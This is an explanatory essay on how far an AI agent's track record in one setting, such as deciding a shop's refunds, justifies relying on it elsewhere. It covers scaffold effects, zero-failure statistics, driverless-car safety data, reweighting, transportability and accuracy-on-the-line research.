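# Should trust earned by an AI system in one setting transfer to another?

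## What it means for an AI system to earn trust in a setting

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps by looking things up, choosing what to do next and acting through other software. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. An agent that has done one job well soon becomes a candidate for another, and an agent that stays in the same job will still meet unfamiliar cases or receive a newer model. Each time, somebody has to decide how much weight to give its past record. Trust transfer means relying on a system in one setting because of its record in another.

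Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests, and it has decided 2,000 so far. Of these, 1,900 were routine (the parcel came back unopened and on time) and 100 were disputed (the customer says the vase arrived broken, but the warehouse says it left intact). The agent got two of the routine requests and five of the disputed ones wrong, and it caused no serious loss. The owner is pleased and is now considering four proposals. She could have the agent decide insurance claims, send it mostly disputed refunds, replace its model with a new version, or raise the largest refund it may grant a hundredfold.

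### Trust, and the evidence for it

Saying that a shop trusts its agent leaves out what the shop trusts the agent to do. Philosophers mostly treat trust as a relation with three terms, in which A trusts B to do X or trusts B in some domain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). People trust a plumber with their pipes but not with their tax return. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Trust* lists critics of this view, including Karen Jones, who argues that it misses a basic kind of trust, which she calls "basal" and which terror often undermines. That kind of trust has no obvious counterpart in a shop's dealings with refund software, so the three-term view is adequate for agents. Psychologists have reached much the same view. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should replace the question "Do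 people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a survey of 48,340 people who were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than in human resources.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI system. They distinguish trust from mere reliance because trust can be betrayed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray her, and they think the same is true of an AI system because it lacks goodwill and commitments. They may well be right about the word "trust", but the shop owner's problem is about reliance and is just as hard under that name.

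In the philosophical account, trust involves accepting some risk, and past a certain point, the more A monitors B, the less A is trusting B. If a clerk reads every refund decision an AI system makes before the money goes out, the shop is relying largely on the clerk. Trust in an agent is therefore best understood as willingness to rely on it for a given task, at a given level of stakes and checking.

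Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how reliable the system actually is at that task, whatever anyone believes. Everett and colleagues stress that people can distrust a reliable system and trust an unreliable one. Nobody can observe an agent's trustworthiness directly. The owner has only a track record, meaning the successes and failures that people have observed while the system was in use. A record of seven errors in 2,000 decisions leaves out any refund that the agent paid because of a convincing lie and that nobody ever questioned.

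A reputation is a public summary of a track record, attached to a name or other identifier. If the shop advertised its agent to other shops as "99.65% correct", that would be a reputation, but it would no longer show the results for routine and disputed requests separately. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish this public history from the private threshold that each user sets for a particular task. Other researchers deny that today's agents can hold a reputation at all.

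### What the record is a record of

An agent's reputation applies to more than its language model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists other components as well. In the shop's case, the model reads each request and works out a decision. The instructions contain the refund policy, and the memory holds notes on earlier dealings with the customer. The tools let the agent search the order database and send a payment, and the controls limit the payment's size. Orchestration software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, passes text between the model and the tools, repeats failed steps and ends the run. The running context is the input the model is working from at that moment, such as the customer's messages so far.

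An agent's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change the configuration.

Two agents with the same model can therefore behave differently. One shop might instruct its agent to give customers the benefit of the doubt, while a competitor using the same model demands photographs and connects its agent to the courier's tracking data. The two agents would agree on most unopened parcels but disagree about the vase. A single operator can also run many copies of an agent, each with its own history, tools and memory. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls each copy an agent instance and notes that instances may behave differently enough to deserve different treatment.

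A model's performance can depend on its scaffold, the software that surrounds it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan before executing it. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed between its best and worst scaffolds by 28 percentage points if runs spoiled by a software defect are excluded, or 14 points if they count as failures. The plain loop also came with a different web tool, so the loop itself may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only about 6 points.

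Other measurements are similarly uneven. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems on a coding test, depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. *AgencyBench* (2026) found a 20.5% gain for Claude 4.5 Opus when it ran in its own maker's framework, though on only ten scenarios. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own paper on its model, reports that one unchanged model's performance held up well across eight scaffold configurations. The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on their scaffold. The survey's narrower range for newer models suggests that they do. Starace predicted the same before running his study, but he found that on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained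 the most from the more structured scaffolds.

In an extreme case, the scaffold accounts for almost all of an agent's record. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, re-examined a test in which agents must collect trade records from a deliberately faulty data service. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, turned the pages and submitted the result. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those decisions to the models and marked the submissions against the true records. Eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1, though some of the zeros may reflect trouble writing out the data more than bad decisions. A buyer who had seen only the original scores would have learned that the scaffold was good but almost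 nothing about the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried τ-bench, which simulates retail customer service and so is closer to the shop's business. There, changing the scaffold shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 on the same scale, but the test had only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, and chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

A larger analysis shows why simply collecting more cases does not solve this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, took 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and asked how far a ranking would survive a change of conditions. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked, with the rest counting as noise. For complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, it came out between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying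 models it was between 0.148 and 0.841. As the number of test tasks grows without limit, the figure for models approaches

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / n]

where σ²(model) is the variance due to the models themselves, σ²(model × scaffold) is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds in the test. The number of tasks has dropped out. Only more scaffolds can shrink the remaining noise, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the figure by at most about 0.10.

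The logic applies to the shop, although these numbers describe rankings and do not translate into the odds of a wrong refund. The 2,000 decisions are evidence about one configuration. Another 20,000 refunds would teach the owner a lot about her agent but rather little about how the same model would perform in another company's software. The same researchers found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, so two agents with equal records may fail different customers.

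### What makes up a setting, and four ways to leave it

They are also evidence about one setting. A setting is the combination of task, mix of cases, environment, stakes and oversight in which a system works. The system's task at the shop is to decide refunds under the shop's policy. The mix is nineteen routine requests for every disputed one. The environment includes the order database, the payment system and the customers, some of whom lie. The stakes depend on how much money a wrong decision can cost and whether the shop can get it back.

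The IMDA framework describes four levels of human oversight: a person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps and handle failures, or merely observe and audit afterwards. One firm can use several levels for the same agent. The framework gives the example of Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was feasible. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of the total, by itself, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Password resets and security changes are different settings for the purpose of judging the agent's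 record, even though the requests arrive in the same queue.

Each of the owner's four proposals changes a different part of this arrangement. Handling insurance claims would be a new task, because the agent would have to interpret policy wording and repair estimates instead of a returns policy, and it would need other tools. Some of what it does now, such as comparing a customer's story with the documents, might still be useful.

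Sending the agent mostly disputed refunds changes the conditions but not the task. This is an example of distribution shift, a change in the mix or kind of cases a system handles compared with those in its training or testing. Here the owner would be choosing the shift, but it can also happen without anyone deciding on it, such as when a courier has a bad month, the shop starts selling glassware, or fraudsters work out which excuses succeed. The agent and its job description stay the same, but its old record may be a poor guide to the new cases.

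A new model version changes the system while the setting stays the same. Editing the instructions, adding a tool or using a different scaffold would also count as changing the system, since each alters the configuration that produced the record.

With a higher refund limit, an error can lose more money, though this can look like the mildest of the four changes because the agent would be doing the same work in the same way. The lack of serious losses in the agent's record is also partly due to the old limit, since an agent that can only pay out small sums has little opportunity to lose a large one. Less checking raises a similar difficulty. If a clerk has been catching mistakes before payment, the record reflects the work of both the agent and the clerk, and it does not show how the agent would do without the clerk.

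Real proposals tend to combine these changes. A higher limit may attract more ambitious fraud, which would shift the distribution of cases. Moving to insurance claims would probably bring new cases, new tools and larger sums at once.

People hold three views on how much the old record should count in the new role. The first is that the agent has proved itself, so the shop should rely on it until there is a reason not to. The second is that the record counts only in part, so that 2,000 refunds equal some smaller number of insurance claims. The third is that the agent must earn trust afresh and starts handling claims with no record at all.

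## How much a track record proves, and how much of it counts elsewhere

The shop's agent has handled 2,000 refunds without causing a serious loss. The owner should work out how much that record proves about refunds, where all of it is relevant, before considering how much it proves about insurance.

### A clean record in the home setting

The simplest model treats every decision as an independent trial with the same unknown probability p of failure, like tosses of a single biased coin. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit for p, a statistician asks how high it could be before such a long clean run became surprising, and the usual threshold for surprise is a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p,

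p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for any n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The more natural estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero for every clean record, however short. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls that estimate "likely optimistic" and uses a bound instead.

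For the shop, 3/2,000 is 0.15%, or about one refund in 670. The "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be lower.

Suppose the owner will tolerate a serious loss in one refund out of 100,000. She would need about 300,000 clean refunds, by the rule of three, to show that the agent meets this target, which is 150 times what she has. Her 2,000 clean refunds do rule out an agent that causes serious losses every week. But they hardly distinguish an acceptable agent from one ten times worse than the target, which would still get through 2,000 refunds without a serious loss 82% of the time.

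The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that the maker of a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the car were about as safe as a human driver, estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

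The largest driverless record is now close to the smaller figure. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so the total cannot be used directly in Kalra and Paddock's formula. But how much a record proves depends heavily on how rare the failure is, and the same miles are plenty for assessing more frequent harms. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

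Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses nothing but the miles, although nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing else about it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from what an assessor believes before the road test. Suppose she is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, fills in everything she has not specified in the least favourable way. It puts the other 10% of her belief on a car that only just misses the target, because a much worse car would probably have killed somebody early in the test. Her odds that the car is safe enough then start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The number of clean miles that closes the gap is

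n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. If she starts with only 10% confidence, the same formula with odds of 1 to 9 gives 476 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock asked for.

The reduction in evidence needed comes entirely from the prior confidence, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The shop's hard limit on each payment is equivalent if software outside the model enforces it. If the owner starts with 90% confidence that the agent is a hundred times better than her target, she would need about 75,000 clean refunds to reach 95%. Her 2,000 clean refunds raise her confidence from 90% to 90.2%.

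Some statisticians object to the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that its pessimism compounds when a decision-maker combines several bounds, and that comparing one option's bound with another's estimate can mislead. An agent with no failures in 100 cases has a bound of 3%, so it can look worse than an agent with one failure in 100, whose ordinary estimate is 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, which means putting everything one knows into a full prior distribution and using the whole resulting distribution to make the decision. Zhao and colleagues also want to include prior knowledge, but they worry that an engineer who has to supply a complete distribution will assert things that nobody knows. With no failures in the data, those assertions can largely determine the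 answer. The candid approach seems better for choosing between two agents, and the conservative one for deciding whether an agent is safe enough to run.

All these figures assume that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, concedes in his slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that manufacturers keep updating their cars and that cities, seasons and traffic differ. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a co-author of the 69-million-mile paper defends the calculation as a check on overclaiming, because a claim that fails even when every past mile is assumed to be relevant will also fail under more realistic assumptions. The owner's target of one in 100,000 fails this check even if she changes nothing.

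### What spoils a record

The rule of three also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction d of serious failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so a shop that notices half of them can claim only a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Detection will also be uneven, since customers complain about wrongful refusals but not about wrongful payments.

Judging a decision afterwards can be difficult even with good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's next manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model she uses. Salako and Muhammad also find that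 logs which record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A refund log that lumps wrongful refusals together with wrongful payments has the same weakness.

Human records have gaps too. Waymo cites an estimate by the US road-safety regulator that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the human injury rate before comparing it with the rate for its own cars. Without the correction, human drivers would look safer than they are, because their crashes are more likely to go unrecorded.

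A record can also mislead when it leaves out difficult cases, which many agents can pass to a person. If the shop's agent had handed all 100 disputed refunds to a clerk, its record would show two errors in 1,900, or about 0.1% instead of 0.35%, although its judgement would be no better. Handing over hard cases is sensible when a clerk is available, but the resulting record covers only the cases the agent kept, so it would be a poor basis for using the agent somewhere without a clerk.

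Finally, cases may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Troublesome inputs tend to arrive together, one error can corrupt the program's internal state, and the environment can become steadily harsher. An agent that wrote a false note about a courier into its memory might misjudge every parcel that courier carried for a week. As an extreme case, suppose the 2,000 refunds came in 100 batches of 20, and the agent got each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The owner would then have only 100 independent trials, and her bound on serious losses would be 3% instead of 0.15%.

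Salako and Zhao's method lets an assessor doubt independence without denying it. In some of their scenarios, a spotless record supports less confidence than a record with some failures. This is probably because isolated failures suggest that the cases vary, whereas an unbroken run of successes could come from one long easy stretch. Reviewing this work in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly affect the conclusions.

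### A new mix of familiar cases

Serious losses are too rare for the owner to learn much about them, but she has seen some ordinary errors and knows which cases they occurred in. This is enough to predict what would happen if she sent the agent more disputed refunds, so that they made up, say, half of its new work.

| Type of refund | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Old share | New share | Weight (new ÷ old) |
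|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,900 | 2 | 0.105% | 95% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Disputed | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 10 |

If the error rate for each type stays the same, the new overall rate is

Σ (new share of type i × error rate on type i) = 0.5 × 0.105% + 0.5 × 5% ≈ 2.55%

The old overall error rate was 0.35%, so the agent would make about seven times as many mistakes per refund without getting worse at its job. A buyer who knew only the advertised "99.65% correct" could not have calculated this without the results for each type.

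The estimate is also imprecise. With five errors in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate on disputed refunds runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. That range alone puts the new overall error rate between about 0.9% and 5.7%.

An AI system's average safety record can hide large differences between places. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. At their average rate for the whole study, human drivers would have about two crashes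 over that distance. The comparison also left out freeways, where Waymo was not yet operating. IIHS limits its findings to the vehicles and driverless operation it studied.

Waymo also uses reweighting, but applies it to the human drivers. Ride-hailing customers may travel to parts of a city that are harder or easier to drive in than average, so Waymo adjusts each city's human crash rate to match the areas where its own cars drive. Crash rates differ widely between places. The human benchmark for crashes with an injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

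Reweighting corrects the expected rate, but at a cost in certainty, because 100 disputed cases now have to stand in for half of the workload. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of cases from the new setting that would be as informative as the old record. Give each old case a weight w, equal to its type's new share divided by its old share. If all outcomes have the same variance σ², the weighted average of the old cases has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², while the plain average of m new cases has variance σ²/m. These are equal when

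m = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the shop, Σw is 2,000 and Σw² is about 10,526, which gives an effective sample size of about 380. That is about four-fifths smaller than the actual record of 2,000 refunds, even though all the refunds were real and the agent has not changed.

Even 380 is too high, because the formula assumes that all cases are equally unpredictable. Disputed refunds go wrong far more often than routine ones, so their outcomes vary more. Using the actual variance for each type brings the figure down to about 210. However, the owner can use the standard formula before she knows any error rates, because it requires only the shares.

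The formula doesn't work for types of case missing from the record. Suppose a tenth of the new refunds will be for parcels sent abroad, which the agent has never handled. Their weight would be a tenth divided by zero. If the owner calculates the effective sample size from the old cases, she will still get a reassuring number, because a missing type adds nothing to either sum. Without further assumptions, the error rate on foreign parcels could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the other nine-tenths of the work keeps its expected error rate of 2.55%, the overall rate could be between 2.3% and 12.3%.

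### When reweighting is the right correction

The calculation also assumed that disputed refunds in the new mix would be like the old ones. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) states this condition for a system that engineers test under deliberately stressful conditions. The testers may change how often each type of demand comes up, but within each type the demands must follow the same distribution as in real use. This condition could easily fail in a shop. If fraudsters learned which stories the agent believes, the disputed refunds would include more of those stories, and the 5% error rate would no longer apply.

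Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory, called transportability, of when such corrections work. An analyst first draws a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what, and marks every place where the two settings may differ. A conclusion is transportable if she can calculate it for the new setting by combining experimental results from the old setting with observations from the new one. For the weighted sum above, the condition is that among cases of the same type, the outcome doesn't depend on the setting.

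The diagram matters because the same figures can require different corrections. Suppose the warehouse staff begin marking every return with a scuffed box as "disputed". The disputed share rises from 5% to 50%, as in the table, but customers are sending back the same parcels with the same stories. If the label does not influence the agent, its error rate will stay at 0.35%, and reweighting to 2.55% would be a mistake. The owner can't distinguish the two situations from her spreadsheet, which would look the same in both, unless she also knows why the share rose.

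If the new setting changes what counts as a correct decision, reweighting old outcomes won't help. An insurer may refuse to pay for breakage in transit that the shop would refund, so approving the claim for the broken vase could be right for the shop but wrong for the insurer. Somebody has to check the agent's decisions against the insurer's rules to learn how often it is right under them.

### Settings that nobody can divide into types

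For insurance claims, the owner has no table of familiar types. Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), derived a limit on how much worse a decision rule can do in a new setting without assuming that the settings share such types. In simplified form, it is

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + ½ d + λ

The term ½ d measures how much the cases in the two settings differ, relative to a given family of decision rules. Any two rules in the family may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½ d is the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates across the two settings that any single rule in the family can achieve.

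The refund example shows how loose the limit can be. Two rules that agree on all routine refunds and disagree on all disputed ones would disagree on 5% of the old cases and 50% of the new ones. If the family contains such a pair, ½ d is 45 percentage points, and the limit on the agent's new error rate is at least 45.35%. That limit is correct but of little use to an owner who can already calculate an expected rate of 2.55%. It does not reflect how the agent's errors were split between routine and disputed refunds.

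The bound is more useful for showing what the owner would have to find out. She can estimate ½ d from undecided insurance claims, because it depends only on what the cases look like and where rules would disagree, but to estimate λ she needs to know the correct decisions in both settings. If the shop and the insurer would treat the same vase and the same story differently, no rule based only on those facts can do well in both places. λ will then be large, and the bound will guarantee almost nothing, however good the refund record is.

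A different approach is to let the old record count, but for less. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the power prior in 2000 as a way for researchers to use data from earlier studies. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible error rate, to a power a between 0 and 1:

updated belief ∝ (likelihood of new data) × (likelihood of old data)^a × initial belief

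For successes and failures, this is the same as multiplying both counts by a. At a = 0.2, the shop's 2,000 refunds with seven errors count as 400 cases with 1.4 errors. An owner who thinks the agent has already proved itself would set a to 1, and one who wants the agent to start afresh would set a to 0.

Suppose a trial then produces four errors in 100 insurance claims. Leaving the initial belief aside, the combined estimate of the error rate is 0.5% if the refunds count in full, 1.1% if they count at a fifth of their weight, and 4% if they do not count at all. The estimate therefore varies eightfold depending on a, the weight given to the refunds.

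The power prior makes the owner less certain of the old error rate without changing the rate itself, since 1.4 errors in 400 cases is still 0.35%. That suits a new setting that might be either easier or harder. When the owner already expects it to be harder, as with the disputed refunds, the discounted estimate will still be too low. She also needs to raise the estimate, by reweighting or by some other explicit assumption about how much harder the work will be.

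### Who sets the discount

The refund record can't be used to determine how relevant it is to insurance. Two agents could have the same true error rate on refunds, though one is excellent at insurance claims and the other hopeless. Their refund records would be statistically indistinguishable, even after a million refunds. More refund data makes the estimate of the refund error rate more precise, but provides no information about how that rate relates to the error rate on insurance claims.

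Zhao and colleagues give a numerical example of how the testing needed in a new setting depends on the assessor's confidence that the system is no more dangerous there. A driverless car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, enough for 95% confidence in its safety there, and its maker wants to use it in City B. If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous in City B, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car must drive about 19 million more miles in City B without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million.

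Zhao and colleagues explain that the last figure is higher than the 69 million that the car needed in City A because the two assessments began with different beliefs. For City A, the assessor had 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. For City B, she believed only that it was probably no worse than in City A. Although the old record seems to have raised the figure, they think it may be unwise to discard it. They add that comparing the answers with and without it can be informative.

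More surprisingly, in their example, clean miles in City A beyond a certain point increase the number needed in City B. The assessor has left open a small possibility that the car is superb in City A but falls short in City B, and an extremely long clean run in City A fits that possibility very well. This result depends on reading her beliefs in the least favourable way, and an assessor who could justify more detailed beliefs might avoid it. Still, it is a reason not to answer doubts about a new setting with a longer record from the old one.

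Somebody who knows both settings must therefore set the discount. Salako and colleagues want the assessor to base her confidence on evidence from similar systems, such as how often comparable changes have made matters worse. They also warn against picking whichever formal assumption gives the most favourable result, which they call "unethical and dangerous". That is a reason not to let the agent's seller choose the discount, since the seller gains when more of the track record counts. The shop owner or an independent assessor is better placed to choose. Either can replace part of the guess with evidence by having a clerk check the agent's decisions on a sample of real insurance claims, or by starting with small claims and expanding gradually.

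### The rule that only an identical case counts

Regulators of safety-critical equipment have long had to decide how to treat a track record when nobody can justify a particular discount. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises a history of successful operation as "proven in use" evidence. According to Salako and colleagues, it accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, so even a slight change in either excludes the history. Read strictly, the rule would give the refund record no weight in any of the owner's four proposals.

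Salako and colleagues suggest that one might reasonably find it "too Draconian" to discard the old record after a change. They accept that the old record is then no longer a sample from the process that the assessor wants to predict, and that even a small change can drastically reduce reliability. But they say such drastic reductions are rare, so the old record is still relevant, only somewhat less so. They find the loss of evidence most disturbing where the required reliability is very high, because there is always too little evidence in those cases to begin with. Under their mathematics, the old record counts in part whenever an assessor can argue that the new situation is probably no worse. The same mathematics covers arguments that a replacement system is at least as good as the old one.

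An advantage of the strict rule is that nobody has to supply a discount, so nobody can inflate one. The disagreement depends largely on how rare it is for a small change to do great harm. Salako and colleagues have in mind systems such as nuclear protection software and driverless cars. There is more reason to doubt that such harm is rare with AI agents, because one model's accuracy depended heavily on its scaffold in Starace's tests. An agent's operator may also change its instructions or tools far more casually than an engineer would alter a reactor's shutdown system.

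If the shop owner strictly refused to count the AI's record in a new setting, she would lose almost no evidence about serious losses, because 2,000 refunds never came close to demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000. But she would lose evidence about everyday errors on a mix of cases with more disputes, and a clerk would have to check about 210 new cases by hand to replace it.

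## Whether skill in one kind of work predicts skill in another

How much an old record should count depends on how well success in the old setting predicts success in the new one. The shop owner can't measure this with one agent and one record, but researchers can test many systems in both settings and compare the results.

### Rankings often survive a change of setting

The best-known study of this kind, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), predates today's agents. It tested image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. The researchers trained each model on one collection of images, then measured its accuracy on unseen images from that collection and on images from a different source. They plotted each model as a dot on a chart, with accuracy in the familiar setting on the horizontal axis and accuracy in the new setting on the vertical axis.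 The study covered more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks.

In most of the tests, the models' scores in the original and new settings fell almost exactly on a line, though Ben-David's bound would have allowed them to scatter widely. One test used satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013 for training and photographs from 2016 to 2018 as the new setting, and it scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. A line still accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. For remakes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the figure was above 99%. Models given more training data or longer training runs moved along the same line.

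The line is straight only on a stretched scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0 and 100%, and a and b are constants for a given pair of settings. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that a is −0.287 and b is 0.768 for one of the remakes. A model that is 95% accurate on the original pictures should then be about 84% accurate on the remake, and one that is 90% accurate should be about 76% accurate. The better model stays ahead, but its error rate more than triples, from 5% to 16%. People score about the same on both sets of pictures.

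If insurance claims and refunds were related in this way, the owner could use refund records to choose between two agents. She would only need to know that b is positive. Predicting how many claims the chosen agent will get wrong is much harder, because it requires the values of both a and b. To estimate those, someone would have to test several agents in both settings and mark their answers, since her own agent provides only one data point.

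### Where the pattern breaks

Miller and colleagues also found settings where the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data disappeared. The most worrying example is Camelyon17, in which a model has to decide whether a small patch of a tissue image from a breast-cancer patient contains any tumour. The new images came from a hospital not represented in the training data, and they differed mostly in how the hospital stained and photographed its slides. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. A hospital choosing among these models by their accuracy at the familiar hospitals would have been choosing almost at random.

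Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, using a simplified world with two categories and many measured features. Suppose the new setting multiplies the average difference between the categories by α, multiplies the random noise by γ, and pushes the averages in some random direction. For a simple linear classifier, the result is approximately

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

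The random push hardly matters when there are many features, because it is unlikely to align with whatever a particular model relies on. The line can fit poorly if the noise in the new setting follows a different pattern from the variation in the old data. In a test that added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, a line explained 93% of the variation between models when the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures, but only 44% when the noise was uniform.

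The linear relationship between performance in two settings can also break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses how the inputs change, as the shop's fraudsters might. An agent that does better than its rivals with ordinary customers may not do better with fraudsters.

Checking whether accuracy in two settings follows a line normally requires marked answers from the new setting, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues instead counted how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. Wherever accuracy in the two settings followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. A researcher can therefore draw the agreement line from unmarked cases and use it to estimate accuracy in the new setting from accuracy in the old one. Where the pattern held, these estimates were off by two percentage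 points or less on average. On Camelyon17, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, so checking agreement would have warned researchers not to rely on the estimates.

The owner could try something similar by running several agents on the same undecided insurance claims. But the evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, and the matching lines appeared only for neural networks. Agents that share a language model may also share its mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

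Errors in the training data can even reverse the pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images. They corrupted each label with a probability of one half and arranged the data so that the region of the world gave a misleading clue to what the image showed. Among models that had memorised all the training labels, those with higher accuracy in the familiar setting had lower accuracy in the new one. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to rely on irrelevant details of the image, which does little harm until a new setting changes those details. In simulations, adding more data with noisy labels raised accuracy in the familiar setting and lowered it in the new one. The correlation stayed positive when the labels were clean and, more weakly, when the models had not memorised all the labels. Corrupting half the labels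 is extreme, but if a company trains an agent on the company's past decisions, the training data will include some mistakes.

A change in the mix of cases can also turn the straight-line relationship into a curve. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on data in which 90% of the examples were of a common type and 10% of a rare type, then tested them on an even mix. This is close to the shop's move from 5% disputed refunds to 50%. The results followed a curve, and over parts of it, models that did better on the common type did consistently worse on the rare one. The curve was most pronounced when the training data offered a shortcut. If most cats in the training pictures are indoors and most dogs outdoors, a model can do well by relying on the background, but it may then mistake a cat in a garden for a dog. Liang and colleagues also found that agreement-based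 estimates are systematically too high when such shortcuts exist.

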